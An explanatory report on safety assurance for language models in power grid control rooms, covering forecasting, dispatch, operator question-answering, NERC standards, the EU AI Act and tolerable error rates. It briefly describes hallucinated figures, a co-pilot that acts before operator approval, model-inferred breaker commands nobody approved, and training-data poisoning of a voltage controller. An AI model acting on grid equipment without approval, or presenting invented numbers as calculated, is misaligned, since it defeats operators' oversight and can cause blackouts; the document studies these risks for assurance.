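# Safety assurance for language models in power grid control rooms: load forecasting, dispatch scheduling and operator question-answering

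## The control room and the three uses of language models

In a power grid control room, a small team of certified operators keeps a regional electricity system within its physical limits, day and night. Researchers and grid companies are now trying language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for three jobs in that room: forecasting demand, scheduling generators and answering operators' questions. Safety assurance means finding out whether operators have good grounds to rely on such a tool. How much assurance a tool needs depends on what its mistakes could do to the grid, which depends on how the control room works.

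### How a control room keeps the grid in balance

Grids store only a small part of the energy they deliver, so generation has to match demand every second. If demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow and the frequency of the whole system drops below its nominal value, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in most other places. If it drops far enough, protective relays automatically cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest.

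The grid also has local limits, because every line and transformer overheats if it carries too much power for too long. Power spreads over all the available paths according to the physics of the network, so operators cannot choose which line it takes. A line can therefore be overloaded even when the region has plenty of generation in total.

A power grid is too large to balance by intuition. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by ERCOT, the organisation that runs the grid for most of Texas, reports about 1,250 generating units with 142.6 gigawatts of capacity, serving more than 27 million customers. An organisation like ERCOT is a grid operator, and the certified person on shift in its control room is a system operator. Together they work through a sequence of computations, each correcting the one before.

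The sequence starts with the load forecast, a prediction of demand for each hour of the next day. Much of that demand depends on the weather, because people use air conditioning on hot afternoons. The next step is unit commitment, the choice of which generators will be switched on in each hour. *RTO in America*, an explainer from the US energy regulator FERC, notes that this choice has to be made early because large plants must be started well before they produce power, and their owners may have to arrange fuel. A big steam plant that isn't committed on Monday evening may not be able to supply power on Tuesday afternoon.

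Forecasts can be wrong and generators can break down, so the plan includes reserves, extra capacity beyond the forecast that can deliver power at short notice. Reserves are commonly at least large enough to replace the largest single unit.

During the day itself, economic dispatch sets the output of each running generator so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. US grid operators do this centrally every five minutes, as Ela, Chen and Gillain, in *System and Market Operations*, describe. (In much of Europe plant owners decide for themselves which units to run after a day-ahead auction, so the steps fall to different parties.) The problem has a compact mathematical form. Ferris (2026), in *Markets and Pricing*, writes it as an optimisation, which with the losses on the lines left out comes to

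$$\min \sum_j c_j(P_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k \in i} P_k - \sum_j F_{ij} = d_i, \qquad F_{ij} = \Omega_{ij}(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Here $P_j$ is the output of generator $j$ and $c_j$ is its cost. The first constraint balances power at every point $i$ of the network, so that generation there minus the flow away equals the local demand $d_i$. The second ties the flow $F_{ij}$ on each line to the difference between the voltage angles $\theta$ at its two ends. Every output and flow must also stay within its limits. Because the flows follow from what the generators produce, a dispatcher who wants less power on a line has to shift production to other generators.

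All of this requires the control room to know the present state of the grid, which raw measurements don't quite provide. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe sensors that report voltages, flows and circuit breaker positions about every five seconds, with errors and small differences in timing. A program called the state estimator therefore runs every five to ten minutes. In the formulation taught at Texas A&M University (2022), it uses the measurements to calculate the system's voltages and angles, and discards bad data. It can identify bad data because there are more measurements than unknowns, so a faulty meter's readings are inconsistent with those of nearby meters.

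The estimate then feeds contingency analysis, which course material from KTH, the Swedish technical university, calls a "what if" simulation. A contingency is the unplanned loss of one piece of equipment, such as a line, generator or transformer. The software simulates each loss on a list in turn and computes where the power would go. If the grid stays within limits after the loss of any single element, it satisfies N-1 security.

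Suppose two parallel lines, A and B, can each carry 600 megawatts and share a flow of 800 equally. Each carries 400, well under its limit. But if lightning takes out A, B has to carry all 800, a third more than its limit. The grid therefore fails the N-1 test even while both lines are working, and the remedy is to cut the total flow to 600 megawatts or less before either line fails.

PNNL's *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (2024), a report from a US national laboratory, notes that mandatory standards require such an assessment every 30 minutes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces these standards for the bulk power system. The energy management system is the software that collects the measurements, estimates the state and tests the contingencies.

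### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short runs of digits. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a tutorial for power engineers, give the standard definition:

$$p(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

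The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The prompt is the beginning of the text. To produce an answer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process.

Developers train such a model in stages. It first learns to predict a very large body of raw text, then learns from examples of instructions with good responses, and finally from feedback. The feedback is either people's preferences between answers or, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, the result of an automatic check. The later stages make the model far more useful and better at calculation, but no stage forces its output to satisfy the balance equation above. Rojas and colleagues point out the most important consequence for a control room, which is that the model presents a number from a trusted calculation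 and a number it made up with the same fluency and confidence. A fluent statement that is false or has no support in its sources is called a hallucination, and a system operator cannot spot one by reading carefully.

Engineers have two main ways of giving a model something firmer to work from.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents or data first, and the model answers from them. Typically the software splits the control room's procedures and standards into passages ahead of time and stores a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each. It converts each question in the same way, finds the closest passages and puts them into the prompt. For live data, it runs an ordinary database query. The operator can then read the passage behind an answer, and a revised procedure takes effect without retraining. However, the search may still find the wrong passage, such as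 a superseded version of the right procedure, or the model may misstate a correct one. If the search finds nothing adequate, the safe behaviour is to decline to answer, which is called abstention. Models readily produce an answer anyway, so designers have to build and test abstention deliberately.

The other way is to let the model call outside software. Take the question whether the grid would stay within limits tonight with line A out of service. The exchange runs roughly like this:

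1. The model turns the question into a structured command that names a program and its inputs.
2. Ordinary software runs that program, here a power-flow solver, which computes the flows from the layout of the network, the generators' output and the demand.
3. The result comes back as text in the model's context.
4. The model calls another tool, or writes the reply.

Rojas and colleagues want to make this a rule. In their design, the model may interpret, plan and explain, but a number reaches the operator only if a trusted tool produced it and it then passed an explicit test against physical and operational limits. If the test fails, the system retries a limited number of times, then reports that it has no answer if every retry fails. An independent check is a test of this kind, done by separate software or against a separate source of data before anyone acts.

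This seems clearly better than having the model do arithmetic in prose, but errors at the first step can still go undetected. If the model sends the solver a query about tomorrow's network instead of tonight's, the solver will return a correct solution to the wrong problem, and that solution will pass a check of physical limits.

### Text models that forecast, and forecasting models

The phrase "language model for load forecasting" covers some quite different things, and evidence about one says little about another.

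One approach to load forecasting adapts a text model to numbers. In the simplest version, the prompt gives last week's demand as digits and the model predicts tomorrow's. More elaborate versions train the model further on demand data, or attach new input and output layers so that it no longer handles the numbers as text. Developers hope that what the model learned from text will help it forecast demand, especially in places with little data of their own.

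A time-series forecasting model is trained on sequences of measurements, not text. ERCOT already uses such models to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads. They predict two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The main forecast averages several standard methods, most of them based on decision trees, and a small neural network for sequences supplements it in some extreme weather. None of these is a language model. Some newer time-series models are harder to distinguish from language models because they use the same architecture, but they are trained only on numbers, so they can't read a storm warning or hallucinate a sentence.

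A language model can also supplement a numerical forecaster with information it lacks. ERCOT suggests that language models could process news, economic reports and weather predictions to estimate how outside events will affect demand. The language model would then adjust the numerical forecast, and that adjustment needs testing separately from the forecast itself.

### Where the three uses fall in the working day, and how an error gets through

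ERCOT lists demand forecasting, support for real-time decisions and access to its knowledge base among potential uses of language models that would need closer study first. It cautions that such models have little training data from the field and are not adapted to physical principles, and that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

Load forecasting comes first in the day, and its errors take the longest to have an effect. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's peak is 50,000 megawatts and the grid operator commits 52,500, leaving 2,500 in reserve. If the peak reaches 53,000, the system is 500 megawatts short with every committed generator working, and no reserve is left to cover a breakdown. System operators can start fast units, buy from neighbours or ask large customers to cut back. If that isn't enough, they disconnect customers in rotation, which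 is called load shedding. A forecast that is too high mostly costs money, because unneeded plants run. The direction of the error therefore matters as much as its size, and a model that is accurate on average can still be dangerous if its forecasts are too low on the hottest days. Operators have hours to notice an error, because later forecasts and actual demand both show it developing, but the plants that could still help may not be able to start in time.

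Scheduling and dispatch affect the equipment more directly. Researchers have tried having a language model write a schedule itself and having it turn a plain-language request into an optimisation model for a solver. Either way, the language model can omit a constraint or get it wrong. Suppose a schedule sends 1,000 megawatts across lines A and B from the earlier example. Each line carries 500 megawatts against a limit of 600, so a check of the present flows shows no overload. If A then trips, B carries all 1,000 megawatts and overheats, and its own protection disconnects it. The power moves to other lines that may not have room for it either, which is how cascading blackouts begin.

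In existing practice, contingency analysis should catch such a schedule before it reaches the grid. But the analysis shares data with the schedule, so it can miss problems caused by errors in that data, and such errors can last a long time. When ERCOT analysed odd prices in its real-time market, it traced most of them to erroneous inputs to the dispatch software, and it reports that some issues could go undetected for over six months. These were pricing errors, not evidence of overloaded lines, but they show that a wrong number can go unnoticed in a mature dispatch process even when people are looking for such errors.

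Operators may put questions to a language model at any time, such as which form a maintenance outage needs in a quiet moment, or which breakers to open in the middle of a storm. ERCOT imagines getting advice on load shedding during emergencies, and the US laboratory NREL has built a prototype control room assistant called eGridGPT. An operator might ask such a tool whether line A can be taken out for maintenance while lines A and B together carry 800 megawatts. The tool might wrongly answer yes because it found B's winter rating, which is too high for the current weather because cold air lets a line carry more. If the operator then opens A's breakers, B will be overloaded within moments.

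An answer from the question-answering tool passes through only one person before it affects the grid, whereas a forecast passes through commitment and dispatch, and a schedule passes through contingency analysis. Good practice is to run a study before any planned switching, and a trained operator may well notice that a wrong answer looks odd. But if the operator skips the study because the tool has already answered, the next routine assessment may be up to half an hour away. The damage also depends heavily on the question. An answer that names the wrong form, for example, is only a nuisance.

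### Advice and control

So far, there has been a person between the model and the equipment. Whether that continues depends on how the grid operator sets up the tool. A NERC white paper from November 2024 distinguishes three modes of operation: active control, co-pilot and decision support.

These categories map onto a simpler division between advisory use and closed-loop control. In advisory use, the tool informs or recommends, and a person decides and acts. In closed-loop control, the tool's output changes equipment settings without a person's approval. Decision support is advisory, and active control is closed-loop. A co-pilot, which works alongside the operator on a task, could be either. If it prepares a switching sequence and waits for approval of each step, it is advisory. If it proceeds unless someone objects, it is closed-loop in practice, because it can act while the operator is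 busy elsewhere and has not approved the step.

Some proposals already come close to closed-loop control. Madani, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids*, survey thirty applications. In one, an operator tells the model to "Prioritize power flow to the hospital district during the storm" and the model translates this into control commands. The operator has approved the goal, but the model infers which breakers should open to achieve it, and nobody has approved those commands unless the design shows them to the operator first. Madani and colleagues call for rigorous testing before any live use.

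Load forecasting fits the division awkwardly. A forecast counts as advisory because it changes no equipment settings. Yet it usually goes straight into the unit commitment software, and no one weighs each of its 24 hourly values as an operator might weigh a recommendation. A person does make a decision later, but about a schedule that no longer shows the forecast.

Advisory use is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. A person who always agrees adds little protection, so calling a system advisory doesn't show how safe it is. The industry is still working out more precise categories. In August, EPRI (2026), the research institute of the US electricity industry, announced a joint project with more than 25 founding members to develop a risk framework for AI in utilities, including levels of autonomy and tiers of use.

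### Verification, validation and assurance

Three terms from engineering describe what it takes to justify relying on a tool. Verification establishes that the tool meets its specification. Validation establishes that the specification suits the job. Assurance consists of the grounds for relying on both: the evidence, and the argument that connects the evidence to a particular use. (Rojas and colleagues call their run-time test of each number a "verification gate", which is a narrower thing. A gate judges one output; verification in the engineering sense judges the tool.)

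The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose a grid operator specifies that a load forecast must have an average error below 2% over a year, and a language model passes verification with 1.8% on past data. The operator still needs enough generators running on the worst afternoon in August, which barely affects an annual average. The model's forecast could be off by 6% that afternoon and the model would still meet the specification. More testing against the same target would never reveal the problem, because the target itself is wrong.

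Question answering has the same problem. A specification might require every answer to agree with the procedure it cites, and a tool could meet this requirement while citing procedures written for a network layout that has since changed.

A model also needs separate assurance for each use. Evidence that justifies letting a model draft a schedule for an engineer to run through contingency analysis would not justify sending the same schedule directly to the generators, because the safety argument in the first case relies partly on the engineer and the analysis. Without them, that part of the argument would have to rely on the model alone.

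## What grid rules and AI rules already require

A grid operator has legal duties as soon as it puts a language model in its control room, although most of the relevant rules don't mention AI. In North America, the main ones are NERC's reliability standards, which govern how operators run the grid and protect its computers. The European Union's general AI law has a clause on electricity supply. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for load forecasts or a maximum rate of wrong answers.

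US law makes NERC's standards binding once FERC has approved them, and either body can enforce them (FERC, 2026, Order No. 919). According to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024, more than 1,800 registered organisations had to keep evidence of compliance with over 100 standards. An organisation's duties depend on its role. A transmission operator runs the lines in an area, a balancing authority matches supply and demand, and a reliability coordinator oversees a wider region. The organisation in each role is responsible for the result, whatever software produced it, so a utility can't excuse a violation by blaming the supplier of its model.

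### Operating standards

TOP-001, the main standard for transmission operators, requires them to assess contingencies every half hour. Under NERC's definition, the assessment must reflect inputs such as demand, generator output, outages and equipment ratings. An outside service may provide it, and nothing in the definition excludes a language model. If a tool reads the latest contingency analysis and reports to the operator that the grid is secure, the analysis satisfies TOP-001 and the tool's report adds nothing to compliance. If the grid operator dropped the analysis and relied on the model alone, it would have to show an auditor that every answer reflected all those inputs, which would be very hard for generated text.

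TOP-010 covers the quality of this information for transmission operators and balancing authorities, and IRO-018 does the same for reliability coordinators. Each organisation needs criteria for judging its real-time data, a way to show system operators the data's current quality, and a procedure for fixing problems. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators need the same for the analysis behind their assessments. For a state estimator, one criterion might be whether the program found a solution. These requirements are the closest the NERC standards come to requiring assurance of a tool's output. If a language model chose which contingencies to simulate, its choices would need such criteria too. The requirements don't cover a day-ahead forecast or, on a natural reading, a chatbot that only explains an assessment made by other software.

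Both standards also require a monitor that warns system operators when the alarm software fails. In the August 2003 blackout, operators at an Ohio utility didn't know that their alarm software had stopped working. A language model that summarises alarms could keep running but leave out a critical alarm, and such a monitor wouldn't detect the omission.

The balancing standards are based on results. BAL-001 limits area control error, which is roughly the gap between a balancing authority's scheduled and actual exchange of power with its neighbours, corrected for frequency. This error may not stay outside its limits for more than 30 consecutive minutes. BAL-002 requires enough reserves to cover the most severe single loss, and recovery within 15 minutes of a large loss. TOP-002 covers forecasts by requiring a balancing authority's plan for the next day to address reserves, demand patterns and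 the expected commitment of generators.

A grid operator can comply with these standards despite a bad forecast. In the earlier example, the operator commits 52,500 megawatts and demand reaches 53,000. If system operators disconnect 500 megawatts of customers quickly enough, the area control error returns within its limits and nobody has violated BAL-001. A clean record under the balancing standards is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster works. Better forecasts would help with the near-term energy reliability assessments covered by BAL-007-1, a standard that applies further ahead. ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies that enforce the standards with NERC, lists it for enforcement from 1 April 2027 in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026).

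Two further standards cover operator certification and training. PER-003 requires certified system operators in the positions that perform reliability tasks in real time. Only a person can hold the certificate, so a model can't fill one of these positions. This doesn't rule out closed-loop control, since control rooms have long used automatic signals to adjust generators every few seconds. PER-005 requires each company to list its real-time reliability tasks and base its training programme on that list. When a task is added or changed, the company has six months to verify that its operators can do it. If a question-answering tool changes how operators prepare switching, the company should treat that as a changed task.

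The training standard matters more because of one benefit that NERC saw in AI. In its 2024 comments, NERC suggested that AI tools would let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. Those are also the people least able to notice a wrong answer. (NERC called its views preliminary, and it took its list of uses from public material that included some text generated by AI.)

Under COM-002, when an operator gives a spoken order to change the state of the grid, the recipient repeats it and the operator confirms or corrects it. A discussion of options doesn't count as an order, so a model's suggestion falls outside the rule until an operator turns it into one. The repetition catches mishearing, but if the model named the wrong breaker and the operator read the name aloud, the field crew would repeat it correctly and open the wrong breaker. The protocol applies to speech between people,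 so it is unclear what a synthetic voice giving the same order would have to do.

### The 15-minute test

Most requirements in NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards depend on whether a computer is a bulk electric system (BES) cyber asset. The BES is the high-voltage network and the larger power plants. The grid operator classifies its own computers under CIP-002, subject to audit.

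A device is a BES cyber asset if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes of the device being needed or going wrong, harm equipment that the grid depends on to operate reliably. The definition disregards redundancy, so the grid operator can't argue that spare equipment would take over. Because the definition includes misuse, a language model tool that stays online while an attacker feeds it false ratings can meet the test as easily as one that crashes.

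A day-ahead load forecaster normally does not meet the test, because it feeds the next day's plan and staff have hours to use another forecast if it breaks. But if a forecaster for the next few five-minute intervals sends its output straight into economic dispatch, a badly wrong value could change generator output at the next run, so the grid operator should expect that forecaster to qualify.

The same distinction applies to a dispatch assistant. One that drafts tomorrow's schedule probably falls outside the definition, because there is time to correct its errors before they affect the grid. One that sends set points to generators clearly qualifies. An assistant that recommends a change for the present interval and leaves the action to the operator is harder to classify. The definition contains no exception for human approval, and guidance published with CIP-002 lists situational awareness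 among the services that matter for reliability. A display that misleads an operator can cause harm within 15 minutes. If operators are expected to act on the advice at once, treating the assistant as covered is both the more cautious and the more natural reading.

Whether a question-answering tool meets the test depends on the questions it handles. A tool that finds the right form for a maintenance outage does not meet it, but one that reads live data and tells an operator whether line A can come out of service might well do so, since a wrong answer could overload line B within moments. Many tools will do both. A grid operator that wants the lighter treatment would have to put the two functions in separate tools and design the document tool so that it cannot access live data. An instruction in the prompt would not be enough.

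A tool that fails the test still normally becomes a protected cyber asset if it sits on the same protected network as the energy management system, because an attacker could use it to reach other systems on the network. Many of the same controls then apply. The required level of protection also depends on the site. Large control centres are classed as high-impact, while many smaller plants are low-impact and have far fewer duties.

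In its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), NERC reviewed whether the CIP standards still match the risks and found that most of the technology that runs the grid now lies outside the medium- and high-impact rules. This gap probably matters most for language models used outside the large control centres. For example, a forecasting firm that serves twenty small wind farms could affect a lot of generation without any of its computers being subject to the strictest rules.

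### Updates, suppliers and confidential data

CIP-010 governs changes to any tool that falls within the CIP standards. The version now in force, CIP-010-4, requires the grid operator to keep a record of the configuration of each high- or medium-impact system, including its software, patches and open network ports. The operator must authorise each change to the recorded configuration and check afterwards that the security controls still work. For high-impact systems, the operator must also test the change beforehand in a way that avoids harming live operations.

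These checks look for security faults. A new version of a language model might leave every port and password rule intact and still answer questions about line ratings worse than the old one, and CIP-010 doesn't require an auditor to check for that. The standard also doesn't specify how to treat changes to a prompt or to the documents a tool searches, though both can alter its answers as much as new software can. Methods of assurance need to cover how to re-test an updated model.

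In March 2026 FERC approved eleven revised CIP standards, including CIP-010-5, to accommodate virtualization, which means running several software versions of a computer on shared hardware. Many organisations would run a language model on their own premises this way. The revised definition of a BES cyber asset includes virtual machines, and CIP-010-5 allows change management that doesn't depend on a fixed record for each server. FERC's order took effect on 26 May 2026. The standards become mandatory at the start of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months later, which is 1 July 2028. Grid operators may adopt them early, in steps that start six months after the order took effect.

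That case also dealt with devices that can't carry out a control the standards require. Until now, a utility had to apply for an exception and propose another safeguard. NERC wanted utilities to judge for themselves when a system was incapable, and utilities supported this because the old process was slow. FERC agreed to drop the approval requirement, but objected that the new exception had no clear limits and no track record. It ordered NERC to write criteria, make utilities report each exception with its replacement safeguard, and send FERC an annual summary. A utility that installs a sealed AI appliance or other opaque product that lacks a required security control will therefore have to report and explain the exception.

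CIP-013 requires a grid operator to have a plan for assessing the security risks of what it buys for high- and medium-impact systems, including how vendors report incidents, disclose weaknesses and prove that software is genuine. FERC found gaps in this standard and ordered NERC to close them by 21 May 2027. *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) describes NERC's spring 2026 draft. Under the draft, a grid operator would have to repeat the risk assessment if more than 24 months passed before deployment for a high-impact system, or 36 months for a medium-impact one. The draft would also require periodic reassessment after deployment and extend the standard to protected cyber assets, with a matching change to CIP-010.

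That addition could extend the rules to a question-answering tool that does not meet the 15-minute test but shares the control room's network. The draft's fixed intervals suit language models poorly because a supplier can replace a hosted model several times within 24 months. The grid operator might catch these changes only through the reassessments after deployment, and only if it treats each new model as a reason to reassess. The new versions of the rules would take effect about 18 months after approval, so around the start of 2029 even if they are approved promptly in mid-2027.

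A retrieval tool needs documents to search, which raises the separate problem of confidentiality. Two standards protect information that could help someone break into the control systems, such as network addresses and security settings. CIP-011 requires methods to identify and protect this information, and CIP-004 controls who may have access to it. Mejia's *Grid Transformation*, a note from the regional body for Texas, identifies these as the two standards that apply when the information goes into the cloud.

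A search index can lead to accidental violations of the access rule. If a firewall manual is indexed along with the switching procedures, an employee who isn't allowed to open the manual might ask an innocent question and get a passage from it. The software has to check the employee's permissions before the search, because once the passage is in the prompt, the model may repeat it.

Grid operators may store such information in the cloud if they control access. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* notes that CIP-004-7, in effect since January 2024, removed three provisions that had unintentionally prevented this. Running a BES cyber asset in the cloud is much harder, because the people who drafted the standards assumed the equipment would be on the grid operator's own site. A hosted language model that gives real-time dispatch advice therefore has no practical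 way to comply if it meets the 15-minute test. The grid operator can run a model on its own machines or restrict the hosted model to less time-sensitive work.

NERC has been trying to open such a route. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* (2026), from WECC, the regional body for the West, reports that the drafting team first tried to revise the existing standards to cover cloud services and add one new standard. By August 2025 the team had dropped this plan in favor of a new series, because the existing standards needed too many changes and the new standard would have been huge. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes this "100-series" as a parallel and more flexible model. The series was still at the informal comment stage in August 2026.

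### AI in NERC's own plans

NERC's staff had instructions to consider AI in the Roadmap. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, lists AI in the project's objective, alongside cloud use and new kinds of intruder. The Roadmap mentions AI as one reason utilities are moving systems into the cloud, and includes attacks on AI tools in the list of risks NERC put to the industry. None of its recommendations is specific to AI. They include stronger login checks, encryption on public networks and a higher priority for the cloud project.

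NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) describes the AI risk narrowly, as an attacker poisoning the training data of an autonomous voltage system, which then makes transformers adjust back and forth until customers lose power. Respondents ranked this risk 18th of the 21 that Buchanan lists, but the ranking is weak evidence because only 88 responses came in and 43 of them showed fatigue with the number of risks. More importantly, the scenario requires an attacker, and the list doesn't include a model misreading a procedure when nobody is attacking it. That omission makes sense for a security review, but it leaves the more ordinary failure for others to address.

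### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under this provision, an AI tool in a grid control room is high-risk only if it is intended as a safety component.

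The Act as adopted defines a safety component in two alternative ways. A component qualifies if it performs a safety function, or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Read alone, the second definition could cover much grid software, since a bad enough dispatch schedule can damage equipment. A recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself, is narrower. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres.

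Under the recital, a tool that sets generator outputs looks like a core function rather than a safety component, because the grid can't run without dispatch. A tool that only warns of an overload looks more like a safety component, which is odd because it has much less power over the equipment. A court might well prefer the broader definition for a dispatch tool whose failure could endanger people. The case for excluding a load forecaster is strongest, because several steps separate its errors from any danger. The classification of a question-answering tool depends largely on the purpose its provider states. A guide to paperwork is plainly not a safety component, but it is hard to argue the same for a tool sold to advise on emergency load shedding.

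The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment, and the provider has to document why. Advisory use alone does not qualify a system. A tool that finds the relevant procedure could qualify, but the exemption would be much harder to justify for one that recommends which breaker to open, because the recommendation influences the decision itself.

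Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system needs:

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Listing foreseeable failures, such as a superseded procedure |
| 10 | Control over the quality of data | Showing that training and test data cover heatwaves and rare outages |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Recording the design, the tests and their results |
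| 12 | Automatic logs | Keeping a trace of each use that could explain an incident |
| 13 | Instructions for users | Stating known limits and expected accuracy |
| 14 | Human oversight | Letting the operator understand, ignore, override or stop the tool |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declaring accuracy measures and resisting poisoned data |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so someone still has to decide how accurate a forecast or an answer about switching must be. For high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, the provider normally checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. A grid operator that builds its own high-risk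 tool on a general model can become the provider. An operator that buys a finished tool has lighter duties, including assigning competent people to oversee it, monitoring its operation and keeping logs.

These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". For the category that includes electricity supply, the new date is 2 December 2027.

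### Guidance, and China's rules

Some of the most specific advice on language models is not legally binding. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Germany and other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a use needs it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a fallback. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments. That advice rules out a model that sheds load by itself, but leaves more room for one that advises on load shedding, provided that the operator really makes the decision.

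The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. A supplement on generative AI (2024) covers hallucination under the name "confabulation". In *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025), Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, expects companies to match their governance and staff skills to the risk of each use. Neither body sets an error rate for control rooms. NERC's white paper of November 2024 states the aim that the system operator should have the final say. This assumes that the operator has the time and information to disagree, which studies of operators at work would need to test.

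China's rules focus on network security. Rules on power monitoring systems that took effect in January 2025 require grid companies to divide their systems into security zones, use dedicated networks for control, and strongly isolate the production control zone from ordinary office systems. A grid company therefore can't simply connect a public chatbot to its dispatch computers. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they generally don't cover a tool that a grid company builds only for its own staff. The government is also promoting adoption. A September 2025 plan from its economic planning and energy agencies calls for specialised large models in the power grid and other energy industries by 2027.

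### Does AI need its own grid standard?

The argument for relying on existing standards is that they already cover the operator's work, whatever tool it uses. A transmission operator has to assess the grid every half hour, whether by solver, language model or hand calculation. If AI makes the assessment worse, TOP-001 and TOP-010 still apply, and a rule about a particular technology could be out of date before it takes effect. NERC's record supports this argument. Its virtualization standards came from Project 2016-02 and become mandatory in 2028. NERC also counts regulatory lag as a risk in itself, giving the example of a utility that cancels a useful security product while it waits for guidance. In 2024 NERC told the Department of Energy that it was working on guidance for new technologies, but it proposed no AI standard.

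Existing standards rarely require evidence that a tool's answers are right. The CIP standards protect the tool from tampering, and the operating standards apply to what happens on the grid. TOP-010 does require such evidence, but only for real-time data and analysis. Waiting for bad outcomes is a poor way to discover an unreliable tool when those outcomes are rare and severe. The cloud project suggests that extending old rules to a new technology can fail even after months of work, and FERC's treatment of the virtualization exception shows that a regulator needn't accept self-assessment where there is no track record.

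The second case is stronger about the gap than about the remedy. A standard for AI as such would cover harmless document searches and would miss a conventional forecaster with the same faults. Extending the quality requirements of TOP-010 to any software whose output system operators rely on, including forecasts and answers to questions, would be narrower and would cover the failures that matter. It would still take years. Until then a grid operator has to set its own requirements for accuracy, and the duties it can't avoid differ by use:

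| Use | NERC operating standards | NERC cybersecurity standards | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead load forecast | Next-day plan and reserves (TOP-002, BAL-002); no accuracy target | Normally fails the 15-minute test | Probably not a safety component |
| Forecast feeding five-minute dispatch | Balancing limits (BAL-001) | Likely to meet the test | Arguable if an error could endanger people or equipment |
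| Draft of tomorrow's schedule | Next-day plan checked against grid limits (TOP-002) | Normally fails the test | Arguable; later checks weaken the case for including it |
| Dispatch advice or control in real time | Half-hourly assessment, balancing, certified staff (TOP-001, BAL, PER-003) | Control meets the test; immediate advice probably does | Unsettled; high-risk on the broader definition |
| Answers from procedures | Training if operators' tasks change (PER-005) | Normally fails the test; access rules apply to confidential documents | Usually outside |
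| Answers from live data, or switching advice | Half-hourly assessment, training, spoken instructions (TOP-001, PER-005, COM-002) | May well meet the test | High-risk if intended to protect people or equipment |

A tool in this table that fails the 15-minute test can still become a protected cyber asset if the grid operator installs it on the control room's protected network.

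## How much error each use can tolerate

No rule sets a maximum error rate, so a grid operator has to derive its own from the harm an error could do. Engineers in hazardous industries first decide how often they could accept a given accident, then work out how reliable the equipment must be. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, describes this tolerable risk as a judgement about both the frequency of an event and its consequences. A control room could tolerate being given a wrong form number every week, but not a wrong answer that overloads a line.

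### From consequences to an error rate

The number of errors per year that get past everyone is roughly

$$\text{residual errors} = N \times p \times (1 - c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of times people use the tool in a year, $p$ is the share of its outputs that are wrong, and $c$ is the share of those errors that someone or something catches in time.

As an illustration, suppose a tool answers 100 questions a day, which is 36,500 a year. If 1% of its answers are wrong, it gives 365 wrong answers. If operators and later checks catch 80% of them, 73 go uncaught, more than one a week. The 80% is an invented figure, and only studies of operators at work can supply a real one. The result depends heavily on it:

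| Error rate $p$ | Uncaught errors a year, $c$ = 0 | $c$ = 50% | $c$ = 80% | $c$ = 95% | $c$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,825 | 913 | 365 | 91 | 18 |
| 1% | 365 | 183 | 73 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 37 | 18 | 7 | 2 | 0.4 |

The figure 18 appears three times. A poor tool with an excellent check lets through as many errors as a very good tool whose users catch only half its mistakes, so we can't judge whether a tool is good enough from its error rate alone.

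To get a requirement, turn the formula round. If the grid operator tolerates $T$ uncaught errors a year, the highest acceptable error rate is

$$p = \frac{T}{N(1-c)}$$

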